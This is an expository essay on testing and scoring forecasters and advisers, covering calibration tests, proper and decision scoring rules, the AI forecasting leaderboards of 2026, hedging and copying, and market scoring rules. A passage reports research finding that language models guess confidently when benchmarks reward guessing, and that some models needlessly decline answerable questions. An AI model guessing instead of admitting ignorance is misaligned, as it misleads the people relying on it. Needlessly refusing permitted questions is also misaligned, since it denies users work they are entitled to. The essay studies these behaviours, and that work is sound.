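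Philip Dawid proposed the calibration test in 1982. It checks whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), he showed that a true expert will never fail it. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass if they see each outcome before making the next forecast and are allowed to choose forecasts partly at random.

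In a simplified version of the method, the forecaster uses only round percentages and keeps a record for each. If some percentage has matched its outcomes so far, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring percentages, say 60% and 70%, such that events happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because events can't happen too rarely after a forecast of 0% or too often after one of 100%. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random. The record of 70% improves if it was picked and the event happens, and the record of 60% improves if it was picked and the event doesn't happen. Since the outcome can't depend on the random pick, no sequence of outcomes can keep making the records worse, and in the long run each percentage approximately matches how often events happen after it.

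Sandroni showed in 2003 that the difficulty extends beyond calibration. His argument uses a game in which an opponent sets the true chances and the forecaster tries to pass a test that nearly always passes anyone who reports the truth. The opponent may pick at random among several sets of chances. If the forecaster knew how likely each set was to be picked, it could report the blend of those sets. The blend is the truth for anyone who doesn't know which set was picked, so the report would nearly always pass. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, says that a player who may randomise does as well without knowing the opponent's strategy as with that knowledge. Some random way of forecasting must therefore pass with high probability whatever the true chances are. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to unlimited series of outcomes, provided that the verdict at any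 point does not depend on forecasts for later periods.

These proofs depend on strong assumptions. The forecaster knows the test in advance, and the test has to pass a true expert whatever the actual chances are, so the client can't rule out even bizarre possibilities. Stewart shows that testing generally becomes possible if the client has beliefs about which chances are plausible and accepts that a true expert will occasionally fail. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) limits experts to theories that can be learned from data, as most statistical models can. The expert names a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies, and an ignorant forecaster can't fake this. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome,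 which the forecaster can sign or refuse. The proofs also show only that a way to cheat exists, and finding it for a complicated test could take an enormous amount of computation.

An adviser that knows the true chances can pass the calibration test and still mislead, as Jain and Perchet (2024) prove in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, by blending honest forecasts. Suppose that A earns a commission on every order, and that the client orders when the forecast is 75% or above. Honest forecasts lead to 60 orders, all from suppliers with a 90% chance of delivering on time. A could instead forecast 75% for those 60 and for 20 suppliers with a 30% chance. On average 60 of these 80 deliver on time, so the forecast is calibrated. A collects 80 commissions instead of 60, while the client makes nothing instead of $3,600. The blending does worsen A's Brier score, which rises from 0.13 to 0.19.

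A second adviser helps the client a great deal. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that if one of two experts knows the true chances, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision, within a fixed number of outcomes, even if the client doesn't know the chances. The argument behind the impossibility results fails here, they explain, because an ignorant expert who reports a blend now faces a rival who knows the true chances and reports them.

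The client can compare A and C using the likelihood ratio, the central method in *On Comparison Of Experts*. The client multiplies the probabilities that A gave to everything that happened, does the same for C, and divides A's product by C's. Over the 90 deliveries, A's forecasts made the actual outcomes about 28 million times as likely as C's did. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic scores. If A always reports the true chances, the probability that a given rival's product ever becomes 100 times as large as A's is at most 1%. In that case, a rival can avoid falling far behind A only by making nearly the same forecasts.

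The cross-calibration test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. C passes an ordinary calibration test because 70% of the suppliers delivered. But among the 60 suppliers to which A gave 90% and C gave 70%, 90% delivered, so C fails the cross-calibration test and A passes. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a true expert passes whatever the others do, while false experts fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) makes clear that this second guarantee requires an informed expert to be present. If all the client's advisers are ignorant, a comparison will still usually rank one of them first.

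### When the advice decides which outcome the client sees

The client in the example ordered from all 90 suppliers. A client will usually order from only some suppliers, so the advice determines which forecasts it can check.

Suppose a client has to order from either supplier X, which has a 60% chance of delivering on time, or supplier Y, which has a 10% chance. The client asks an adviser that knows both figures, orders from whichever supplier looks better, and scores the adviser only on its forecast for that supplier. If the adviser is honest, the client orders from X, and the adviser's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser says 5% for X and 10% for Y, the client orders from Y, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The adviser gets a better score by lying because Y's failure is easier to predict and the false forecast for X is never scored.

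Chen and colleagues give an example with a different motive. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. That forecast gave solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. The next expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If it says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because it did not change the wind forecast. If it also claims wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

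Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the client always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all options alike can make honesty strictly the best policy. Later work has found several ways around this, each with a drawback.

Chen and colleagues have the client choose at random, with some chance of picking each option, and divide the score by the probability of the choice made. If the client orders from the better-looking supplier 90% of the time and from the other 10%, a score based on the less likely choice is multiplied by ten but arises only a tenth of the time. An honest adviser's expected total penalty is therefore 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever supplier is the favourite, and saying 5% for X would raise it to 0.63. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely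 to be marked count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same correction to score a group of learning agents that advise on a decision.

The client must sometimes order from Y even though it knows Y is the worse choice, which lowers its chance of an on-time delivery from 60% to 55%. It could reduce the probability of choosing Y to 1%, but then the score for Y would be multiplied by 100, and if Y happened to deliver on time, the adviser would lose 81 points for an honest forecast. Advisers would presumably want a high fee for carrying that risk. The client also has to place the order with Y whenever the random draw selects it. Small trial orders, where possible, may be the cheapest way to do this.

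Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, avoid random choice by asking for a recommendation and giving the adviser a share in the result. Let y be 1 if the recommended supplier delivers on time and 0 if not, and let m be the chance that the adviser reports for it. One of their simplest rules pays the adviser

my − m²/2

This is like letting the adviser buy shares that each pay 1 on delivery, at a price that starts at zero and rises with each share bought. An adviser that believes X has a 60% chance of delivering buys until the price reaches 0.6, which earns it 0.18 on average. Recommending Y would earn it only 0.005 on average, so it recommends X and reports 60%.

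Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected value to the client, but nothing else. If the client also paid for an accurate forecast of the delivery day, the adviser would lean towards suppliers whose delivery day is easy to predict, including one that is reliably three weeks late. A client with several advisers must also prevent any of them from betting against its success. The shares have to be large enough to outweigh the advisers' other interests. If a point is worth $10, an adviser that falsely reports 60% for Y loses $1.20 on average instead of gaining $1.80, so Y can buy the recommendation with any bribe over $3.

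*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) deals with such interests by having the client compensate the adviser for any loss from the client's choice. In principle this would work on D, but the client would have to know what D's suppliers are paying and match it. The model also assumes that the client's choice does not affect the event being forecast.

The client could use two advisers instead. In Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), one adviser's gain is the other's loss, and the client believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one adviser says 5% for X and the other says 60%, the client orders from X and the first adviser loses to the second. The client doesn't have to choose at random, but it needs two well-informed advisers that aren't working together. If one controller runs both, their gains and losses cancel out and the score gives the controller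 no reason to be honest.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has advisers predict a signal that the client will see whatever it decides. For example, a client might ask which suppliers will answer a test enquiry within a day. This works to the extent that the signal is related to the actual outcome. Sometimes the client can see the actual outcome of an option it didn't choose, as when other companies order from both X and Y and publish the results. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats most of these methods as interchangeable ways to score advice against something the advice could not influence.

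Advisers can also escape scoring by recommending that the client do nothing. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert that recommends either a risky action, such as surgery, or a safe one that reveals nothing about the expert's competence. People put more effort into carrying out the advice of an expert with a high reputation, so a failure is harder to blame on poor execution. If failures are at least as informative as successes, the expert requires stronger evidence to recommend the risky action as its reputation grows. A bonus for each success can offset this. The paper presents these results as predictions to be tested, but they suggest that a client should be wary of a highly rated adviser that seldom recommends acting.

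### The records of AI forecasters in 2026

Public tournaments already score AI forecasters in large numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Its market questions come from prediction platforms, and its dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. On ForecastBench's index, according to Epoch AI, 100 is a perfect score and 50 is an uninformed guess. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, on which the best AI system, from the company Cassi, still scored below the superforecasters.

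| Questions | Superforecasters (number settled) | 95% interval | Cassi (number settled) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 63.9 (521) | 62.6–65.2 | 61.5 (1,421) | 60.8–62.2 |
| Market | 80.3 (56) | 76.3–85.8 | 75.8 (200) | 73.5–78.7 |
| Overall | 70.9 (577) | 69.2–72.7 | 67.9 (1,621) | 66.9–69.0 |

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) translates the market scores into Brier scores of roughly 0.039 and 0.059.

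By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that a newer Cassi system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, so a shortfall as large as the one observed would be common if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This does not prove that they are, and the institute says only that parity is "likely".

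The comparison also relies on answers the superforecasters gave in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, also objects to the number of AI entries. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it quotes a participant who points out that, with enough attempts, one system will beat the superforecasters' score by chance. Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses early results. By April, after more questions had been resolved, only one did.

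The market questions are also a weak test of skill because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any forecaster had improved on that price. Of 527 forecasters on 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 527 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 26 false successes if every forecaster were only as good as the price. The newer Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest.

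Some reports that AI systems match human forecasters rely on questions that had already been settled when the system answered them. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system scored 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, on two past rounds of ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* objects that in such tests an AI may find the answer in material published afterwards. The system's developers found such leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A test on 64 live markets avoided this problem but was too small to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

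The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison because humans and bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the human forecasts. In its early 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of a team of top bots with those of the professionals. The bots scored 1.25 points worse, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 better. A year earlier, on 93 questions, they had scored 20 points worse. If the new gap of 1.25 points is real, it would take around 830 shared questions to reach two standard errors.

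Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, so they did better than the team result suggests. Metaculus ranks forecasters by total score rather than average score, because a bot that answers few questions can get a high average by luck. One bot that answered only 51 questions would have placed in the top five by average score, but it placed 41st by total score.

Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds. Other AIs came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times reports in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, warns that these results are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Its writer works with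 Preseen, one of the companies that build these bots, so his warning goes against his own interest.

These records are good evidence that the best AI systems can forecast about as well as skilled people on the kinds of questions tested. They are weaker evidence about which of the leading systems is best, since the intervals overlap. They also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best model's Brier score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in one year, so a table from the previous year may rank models that nobody uses any more. And as far as anyone knows, no supplier was paying the bots for particular answers, so a client can learn little about honesty from these results.

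Most of the questions also asked only what would happen, while a client usually wants to know what would happen if it made a certain choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is working on a benchmark to measure the difference.

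## Advisers who take no position

An adviser can protect its record without lying by never saying anything that could turn out badly wrong. It can quote the base rate in every case, word its answers so vaguely that no outcome contradicts them, answer only easy questions, or decline to answer. Any of these can be honest. For example, an adviser that knows nothing about a particular supplier should quote the base rate or admit that it doesn't know. An adviser that knows more than it says is being evasive, but the client sees the same answer from both.

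### Quoting the base rate

In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" were correct, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996). That shows little about his skill, because tornadoes are rare. If tornadoes followed fewer than 5% of his forecasts, someone who always forecast "no tornado" would also have been right more than 95% of the time.

Murphy had shown in 1973 how to separate what a forecaster knows from how predictable the events are. His method, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out, splits the Brier score into three parts:

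Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, the client groups the cases by forecast. Let f be the forecast for a group, o the share of that group in which the event happened, and b the base rate across all cases. Calibration error is the average of (f − o)², resolution is the average of (o − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b). Both averages count every case once, so larger groups have more weight.

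The formula follows in two steps. First, the average squared miss within a group is (f − o)² + o(1 − o), where the first term is the calibration error and the second is the variance of the outcomes. Second, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses the law of total variance to show that the variance within groups, averaged over all cases, equals the total variance b(1 − b) minus the resolution, which is the variance between groups.

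For the 90 suppliers, b is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.21. Of the suppliers to which A gave 90%, 90% delivered on time, and of those to which it gave 30%, 30% did, so A has no calibration error. Its resolution is ⅔ × 0.2² + ⅓ × 0.4² = 0.08.

| Adviser | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0% |
| D | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 | −30% |

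A and C are both perfectly calibrated, so the whole gap between them comes from A's resolution. D separates the suppliers no better than C does and is also miscalibrated. A client could correct D's forecasts by reading every 95% as 70%, but they would then be the same as C's. Resolution also detects the blending described earlier, since A's fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when it hid 20 weak suppliers among its 75% forecasts.

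The last column shows skill relative to the base rate, which is the most practical of these measures:

skill = 1 − Brier score/(b(1 − b)) = (resolution − calibration error)/uncertainty

An adviser that quotes the correct base rate every time has a skill of 0, and a perfect one has a skill of 100%. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) uses the same measure for match predictions. Measuring skill makes scores on different sets of questions easier to compare. If 95% of suppliers delivered on time, an adviser that always said 95% would have a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than A's 0.13, but a skill of 0.

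The client has to decide which base rate to use. The 70% was known only after the deliveries, so a benchmark based on it relies partly on hindsight. Suppose earlier orders had suggested 60%. Forecasting 60% for every supplier would have scored 0.22, and C would have had a skill of about 5% for its better estimate of the base rate.

Small groups also distort calibration error and resolution. If an adviser gave 90 different percentages, each group would contain one supplier, and resolution would be 0.21, the maximum, even if the adviser had picked the percentages at random. Calibration error would rise by as much as resolution, so the Brier score and the skill would not change. A client with few outcomes should therefore rely on skill, and look at resolution only after combining similar forecasts into larger groups.

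C's skill of 0 could mean that it is hiding something, or that it is honest about what it knows but has had no reason to find out more. If investigating a supplier costs $5 and would raise C's resolution to 0.08 without harming its calibration, C gains from investigating only if the client pays more than $62.50 per point of improvement in the Brier score on that supplier.

### Wording that no outcome can contradict

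Suppose another adviser tells every client that delivery on Friday looks achievable, though delays remain possible. The adviser can claim to have been right whether or not the parts arrive on Friday. If 90 clients accept this and each leave a good rating, its Beta score is 91/92, or 0.99, compared with A's 0.83. The client can't calculate a Brier score for this adviser because it never gave a probability.

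An imprecise answer can still be honest and scorable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast two answers to a question about a date, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". Someone who knows only the season should give the second, which will be wrong if the date was in May. Similarly, a delivery forecast of "within two weeks" is less useful than a particular day, but the client can check it, unlike "in due course".

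The client can turn vague words into a number before the outcome is known. If it reads "likely" as 70%, it should tell the adviser so and let the adviser correct the figure. If the adviser refuses to give any figure, the client can record the base rate as the adviser's forecast, so that the adviser earns no credit for a prediction it didn't make.

A bare yes or no is easy to score but hides how confident the adviser is. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy's 1993 judgement that ignoring uncertainty generally causes the largest possible loss of a forecast's quality and value. For example, if A answered "yes" for the suppliers to which it gives a 90% chance of delivery, a client that needs a 95% chance might place 60 orders it should have avoided.

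### Answering only easy questions

An adviser that can choose its questions can improve its Brier score without learning anything. If it answers only about suppliers that deliver 98% of the time and always says 98%, it scores 0.02. Its skill score is 0 if the client uses the base rate for those suppliers as the benchmark, but to do that the client must know that they are unusually reliable.

Suppose A answers only about the 60 suppliers to which it gives 90%. Its Brier score improves from 0.13 to 0.09. If the client could already see that these 60 were safe, perhaps because they are large firms with long records, A has told it nothing new. If A alone could identify them, its choice of which suppliers to assess is useful. A's silence about the other 30 is then a warning, since only nine of them deliver, but it doesn't appear in A's record. The client should therefore also record the outcomes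 for suppliers that A skips.

A specialist can reasonably decline some questions. An adviser on electronics suppliers, for example, may have nothing to say about steel. The client can allow this if the adviser names its field before seeing the questions, because the adviser then can't skip the difficult ones within that field.

If every adviser has to answer the same questions, the client can enter the base rate wherever an answer is missing. On the 30 suppliers that A skipped, the base rate of 70% scores 0.37, while A's own forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. A's overall score becomes 0.18 and its skill falls from 38% to 13%. In general, an adviser that believes the chance is q but lets the client enter b expects to score (q − b)² worse on that question than if it had answered q. It loses nothing by staying silent when it knows only the base rate, and it can't expect to gain by hiding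 what it knows.

### Putting a price on silence

This method works for forecasts, but many questions ask for an answer without a probability, such as which party a clause makes liable. The client can then give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for none, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, where t is the lowest confidence at which it wants an answer. An adviser with confidence q expects to score

q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t)

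This is positive only if q is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9. The penalty is the ratio of the client's possible loss to its possible gain, so a client that stands to gain $100 or lose $300 should deduct 3 points for a wrong answer.

An adviser might be 90% sure of its answers to 60 questions and 50% sure of its answers to another 40. If it answers all 100, it gets 74 right and 26 wrong on average. If it answers only the first 60, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong. Counting only right answers therefore favours guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the adviser averages −4 points by answering everything and 36 by skipping the 40 hard questions.

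Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that language models guess because most tests reward guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but might still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing errors. If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so a model that admits ignorance looks worse than one that guesses.

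*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human ratings, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Clients that rate advisers before learning whether the advice was right could easily reward confidence and fluency too.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested part of the argument on four models released in 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They added a check in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and gives the first only if they agree. The table shows percentages calculated from their published scores, which may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

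| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 72 |
| with the check | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 53 |
| with the check | 42 | 14 | 44 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 51 |
| with the check | 36 | 15 | 49 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 55 |
| with the check | 34 | 20 | 46 | 63 |

The check reduced errors in all four models but also led to fewer right answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it raised every score. This supports the claim that accuracy is a poor incentive, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. Measuring that would require comparing models trained under different scoring rules.

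Stating the penalty in the question helped. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, and the check then improved the results at every penalty. This included a penalty of zero, where the instructions told the model to choose the better of its two answers instead of declining. But without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

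A client should therefore ask what share of questions an adviser answers and what share of those answers are right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy over all questions, but with a penalty of 1 it scored 0.07 without the check, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.05 and Grok 4 at 0.02. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the models, so the change in ranking matters more than the ranking itself. With GPT-5, the check is worthwhile for any client that wants answers only above about 19% confidence. A client that needs 75% confidence would roughly break even on the answers that remain.

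OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real questions can't be answered however able the model is, so even better models will sometimes need to decline. But an adviser can also decline too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older GPT models with a method that includes an instruction to decline when evidence is missing. On 50 questions, they gave the right response, counting correct refusals, 96–98% of the time, but two of them declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. In a second test, the models should have declined all 100 questions, so a program that always refused would have had a perfect score. To detect needless refusals, the client has to include some questions it knows the adviser can answer.

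### Why a good reputation encourages hedging

An adviser that wants to seem competent may hide what it knows even if nobody pays it to. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert that receives a private hint about an event and makes a report. The client later sees the outcome and revises its opinion of the expert's ability. Economists call the report cheap talk because it has no direct effect on the expert's payoff.

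In the simplest case, there are two possible outcomes and two possible hints, and the expert doesn't know its own ability. Suppose that 70% of suppliers deliver on time and that the expert's hints are right 65% of the time. After an unfavourable hint, the chance of delivery falls to 56%, so predicting delivery is still more likely to be right than predicting failure. The expert therefore predicts delivery after either hint, and a client that understands this learns nothing from the prediction.

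A favourable hint raises the chance of delivery from 70% to 81%. The client stands to gain $100 or lose $300 on each order, so it needs a chance of at least 75%, and ordering after favourable hints would make it $25 per order on average. But the client can't tell which hint the expert received, so it has only the base rate of 70% to go on and orders nothing.

In this case the adviser reports honestly only if its hints are right at least as often as the more common outcome occurs. If its hints are right 80% of the time, an unfavourable hint lowers the chance of delivery to 37%, so warning the client is the safer choice. Hedging is therefore most tempting when the event is predictable and the adviser is only moderately accurate, which makes a warning about a usually reliable supplier especially hard to obtain.

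Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when hints can be of any strength, the expert cannot be completely honest except in special cases. In their main examples, the expert moves its report towards what everyone already expects, because the client is likely to blame an extreme report on poor information. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) finds that in a related model the expert can credibly convey the direction of its information but not its strength. It could tell the client that a supplier looks better or worse than usual, but not by how much.

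Reputation can lead advisers to exaggerate rather than be cautious. Experts that know how able they are may exaggerate to seem abler if the client expects them to state what they believe, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. A contest that only the best scorer wins can also encourage exaggeration, as in the earlier example of ten advisers competing for one contract.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had people play the game in a laboratory and found some support for the model. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty. The experiment also produced two patterns that the theory did not predict.

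How much the client loses depends on how the adviser hedges. Suppose A changes its 90% forecasts to 75% and its 30% forecasts to 60%. Its Brier score worsens to 0.175, but its resolution is still 0.08 because the two groups remain separate. With enough outcomes, a client can learn to read 75% as 90% and 60% as 30%, as long as A keeps hedging the same way. If A instead says 70% for every supplier, the client can't recover the original forecasts.

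### What the client can fix in advance

The client can prevent much of the hedging by asking for probabilities and paying by a proper scoring rule. The expert with the unfavourable hint then does best by reporting 56%, rather than having to choose between "deliver" and "fail". Ottaviani and Sørensen show that suitable payments can restore honesty in their model. The payments have to exceed what the adviser gains from impressing the client, so the client should base future business on the same score and not on how confident or sensible the forecasts sounded.

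It also needs to set the questions before anyone answers. In the supplier example, it would list all 90 suppliers, require a probability for each by a stated deadline, and fill in any missing answer with the base rate from its earlier orders. An adviser then can't build a record from only the 60 safest suppliers or submit forecasts after the first deliveries arrive.

The client and its advisers should agree in advance how each question will be settled. "On time" might mean that the whole order reaches the warehouse by six o'clock on Friday, according to the warehouse's log. The terms should also cover orders that the client cancels or changes. Otherwise an adviser that forecast a 95% chance of on-time delivery can argue that 80 parts out of 100 counted as a delivery, or that the failure was the client's fault.

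Strict terms will sometimes give results that don't match what the client cares about. A supplier that delivers 99 parts out of 100 has failed under this definition, though the missing part may not matter. If such cases are common, the client can also ask how many parts will arrive. It can accept rare cases, because the same rule applies to every adviser that answered the same questions.

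## Advisers who copy and clients who never rate

Setting questions and deadlines in advance does not stop B from copying, since B answers every question on time by repeating A's forecasts. The copying does not hurt a client that consults only B, because B's forecasts are as good as A's, but it misleads a client that consults both and takes their agreement as confirmation.

### Counting one opinion twice

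The base rate of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and A's forecast of 90% to odds of 9 to 1. Whatever A knows about the supplier has therefore multiplied the odds by 27/7, or about 3.9. If B had reached 90% from separate evidence, the client should multiply by 27/7 again:

7/3 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 243/7 ≈ 34.7

Odds of 34.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 97%. But B has no evidence of its own, and still only 90% of these suppliers deliver on time. The same calculation turns two forecasts of 30% into 7%. Using B's forecasts as well as A's worsens the client's Brier score over the 90 suppliers from 0.13 to 0.15.

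The mistake can be expensive. A client that gains $100 from an on-time delivery and loses $1,900 from a failure should order only when the chance of on-time delivery is above 95%. It would order nothing based on A's forecasts alone, but after adding B's, it orders from all 60 suppliers that A rated at 90% and loses an average of $100 per order. With four copiers instead of one, the client would raise its estimate for those suppliers from 90% to 99.95%.

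Copying also discourages advisers from investigating. Suppose the client pays $8 per supplier to the best-scoring adviser, splitting the money if there is a tie, and A spends $5 investigating each supplier. Without B, A makes $3 per supplier. If B copies A and ties, each receives $4, so A loses $1 while B makes $4. If A then stops investigating, B has nothing to copy and the client has no useful forecasts.

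### Paying for what a forecast adds

The client can avoid this by paying each adviser only for improving on what it already knew. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a way to do so called a market scoring rule. The client posts a shared forecast, which any adviser may change. Once the outcome is known, each adviser receives the difference between the logarithmic score of its forecast and that of the forecast it replaced:

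payment = ln(new probability of what happened) − ln(previous probability of it)

The shared forecast starts at the base rate of 70%, and A moves it to 90%. The table shows what A earns and what B or D would earn by moving next, if 90% is right.

| Move | If on time | If failed | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves 70% to 90% | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.116 |
| B leaves it at 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B moves 90% to 97% | 0.08 | −1.27 | −0.058 |
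| D moves 90% to 95% | 0.05 | −0.69 | −0.021 |

B earns nothing by agreeing with A, and loses if it takes A's forecast as a reason to go higher. D loses far more on the 30 suppliers that A put at 30%, about 1.5 points each. If a point is worth $10, D loses about $460 across all 90 suppliers, and the suppliers would have to cover that loss. A could then earn the same amount by moving the forecasts back.

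Hanson points out that paying a group of forecasters costs no more than paying one, because each payment is measured from the previous forecast and the total depends only on the first and last forecasts. If the starting forecast is 70%, the client pays at most 1.20 points, or $12, per supplier, however many advisers take part. In the earlier *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson notes that the rule works as an automatic trading partner when there are many participants and as an ordinary scoring rule when there are few. The client can therefore use it even for a question that only one adviser answers.

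However, the rule rewards whichever agent reports information first, even if another agent found it. If A sends its forecast to another client in the morning and B sees it there, B can change the shared forecast before A does and collect the 0.116.

An adviser may also do better by waiting. Suppose a supplier delivers on time only if the parts are ready and a lorry is free, two independent events that each have a 50% chance. One adviser knows whether the parts are ready, the other knows whether a lorry is free, and the shared forecast starts at 25%. The first adviser to report scores 0.22 points on average, while the second scores 0.35 because it can also use what the first report revealed. Both advisers therefore have a reason to wait, and the client may get no useful forecast until just before the delivery.

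An adviser that can move more than once may mislead the others. Suppose A believes the chance is 90% but first lowers the forecast from 70% to 40%. Another adviser takes this as bad news, adds some mildly unfavourable information of its own, and lowers the forecast to 20%. A then raises it to 90%. On average, A's two moves earn 0.71 points instead of the 0.116 it would earn by moving straight to 90%, and the other adviser loses 0.60. If nobody reacts to the false move, A's two moves together still earn 0.116. Advisers that expect such tricks will ignore one another's moves, including the honest ones.

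The client can prevent both problems by letting each adviser report only once, in an order the client draws at random for each question. An adviser then can't choose to wait and can't profit from how others react, so it does best by reporting what it believes. But A also can't update its forecast when news arrives.

### Numerai and Metaculus

Numerai, a hedge fund that says it manages about $700 million, trades on a weighted average of stock predictions from outside participants' models, which it calls the Meta Model. Each model is weighted by how much of Numerai's currency its participant has staked on it. Part of each participant's reward depends on what their model adds to the Meta Model.

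To calculate this contribution, according to Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)*, the fund puts the model's predictions and the Meta Model on the same scale. It then subtracts from the predictions whatever the Meta Model already explains, and measures how well the remainder matches the target, which is based on later stock returns. If the target is on the same scale too, the result is

contribution = r(model, target) − r(model, Meta Model) × r(Meta Model, target)

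where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose the Meta Model has a correlation of 0.03 with the target, since stock returns are very hard to predict. An exact copy of it contributes 0.03 − 1 × 0.03 = 0. A model that is just as accurate but has a correlation of 0.95 with the Meta Model contributes 0.0015. A less accurate model, with correlations of 0.02 with the target and 0.2 with the Meta Model, contributes 0.014, over nine times as much.

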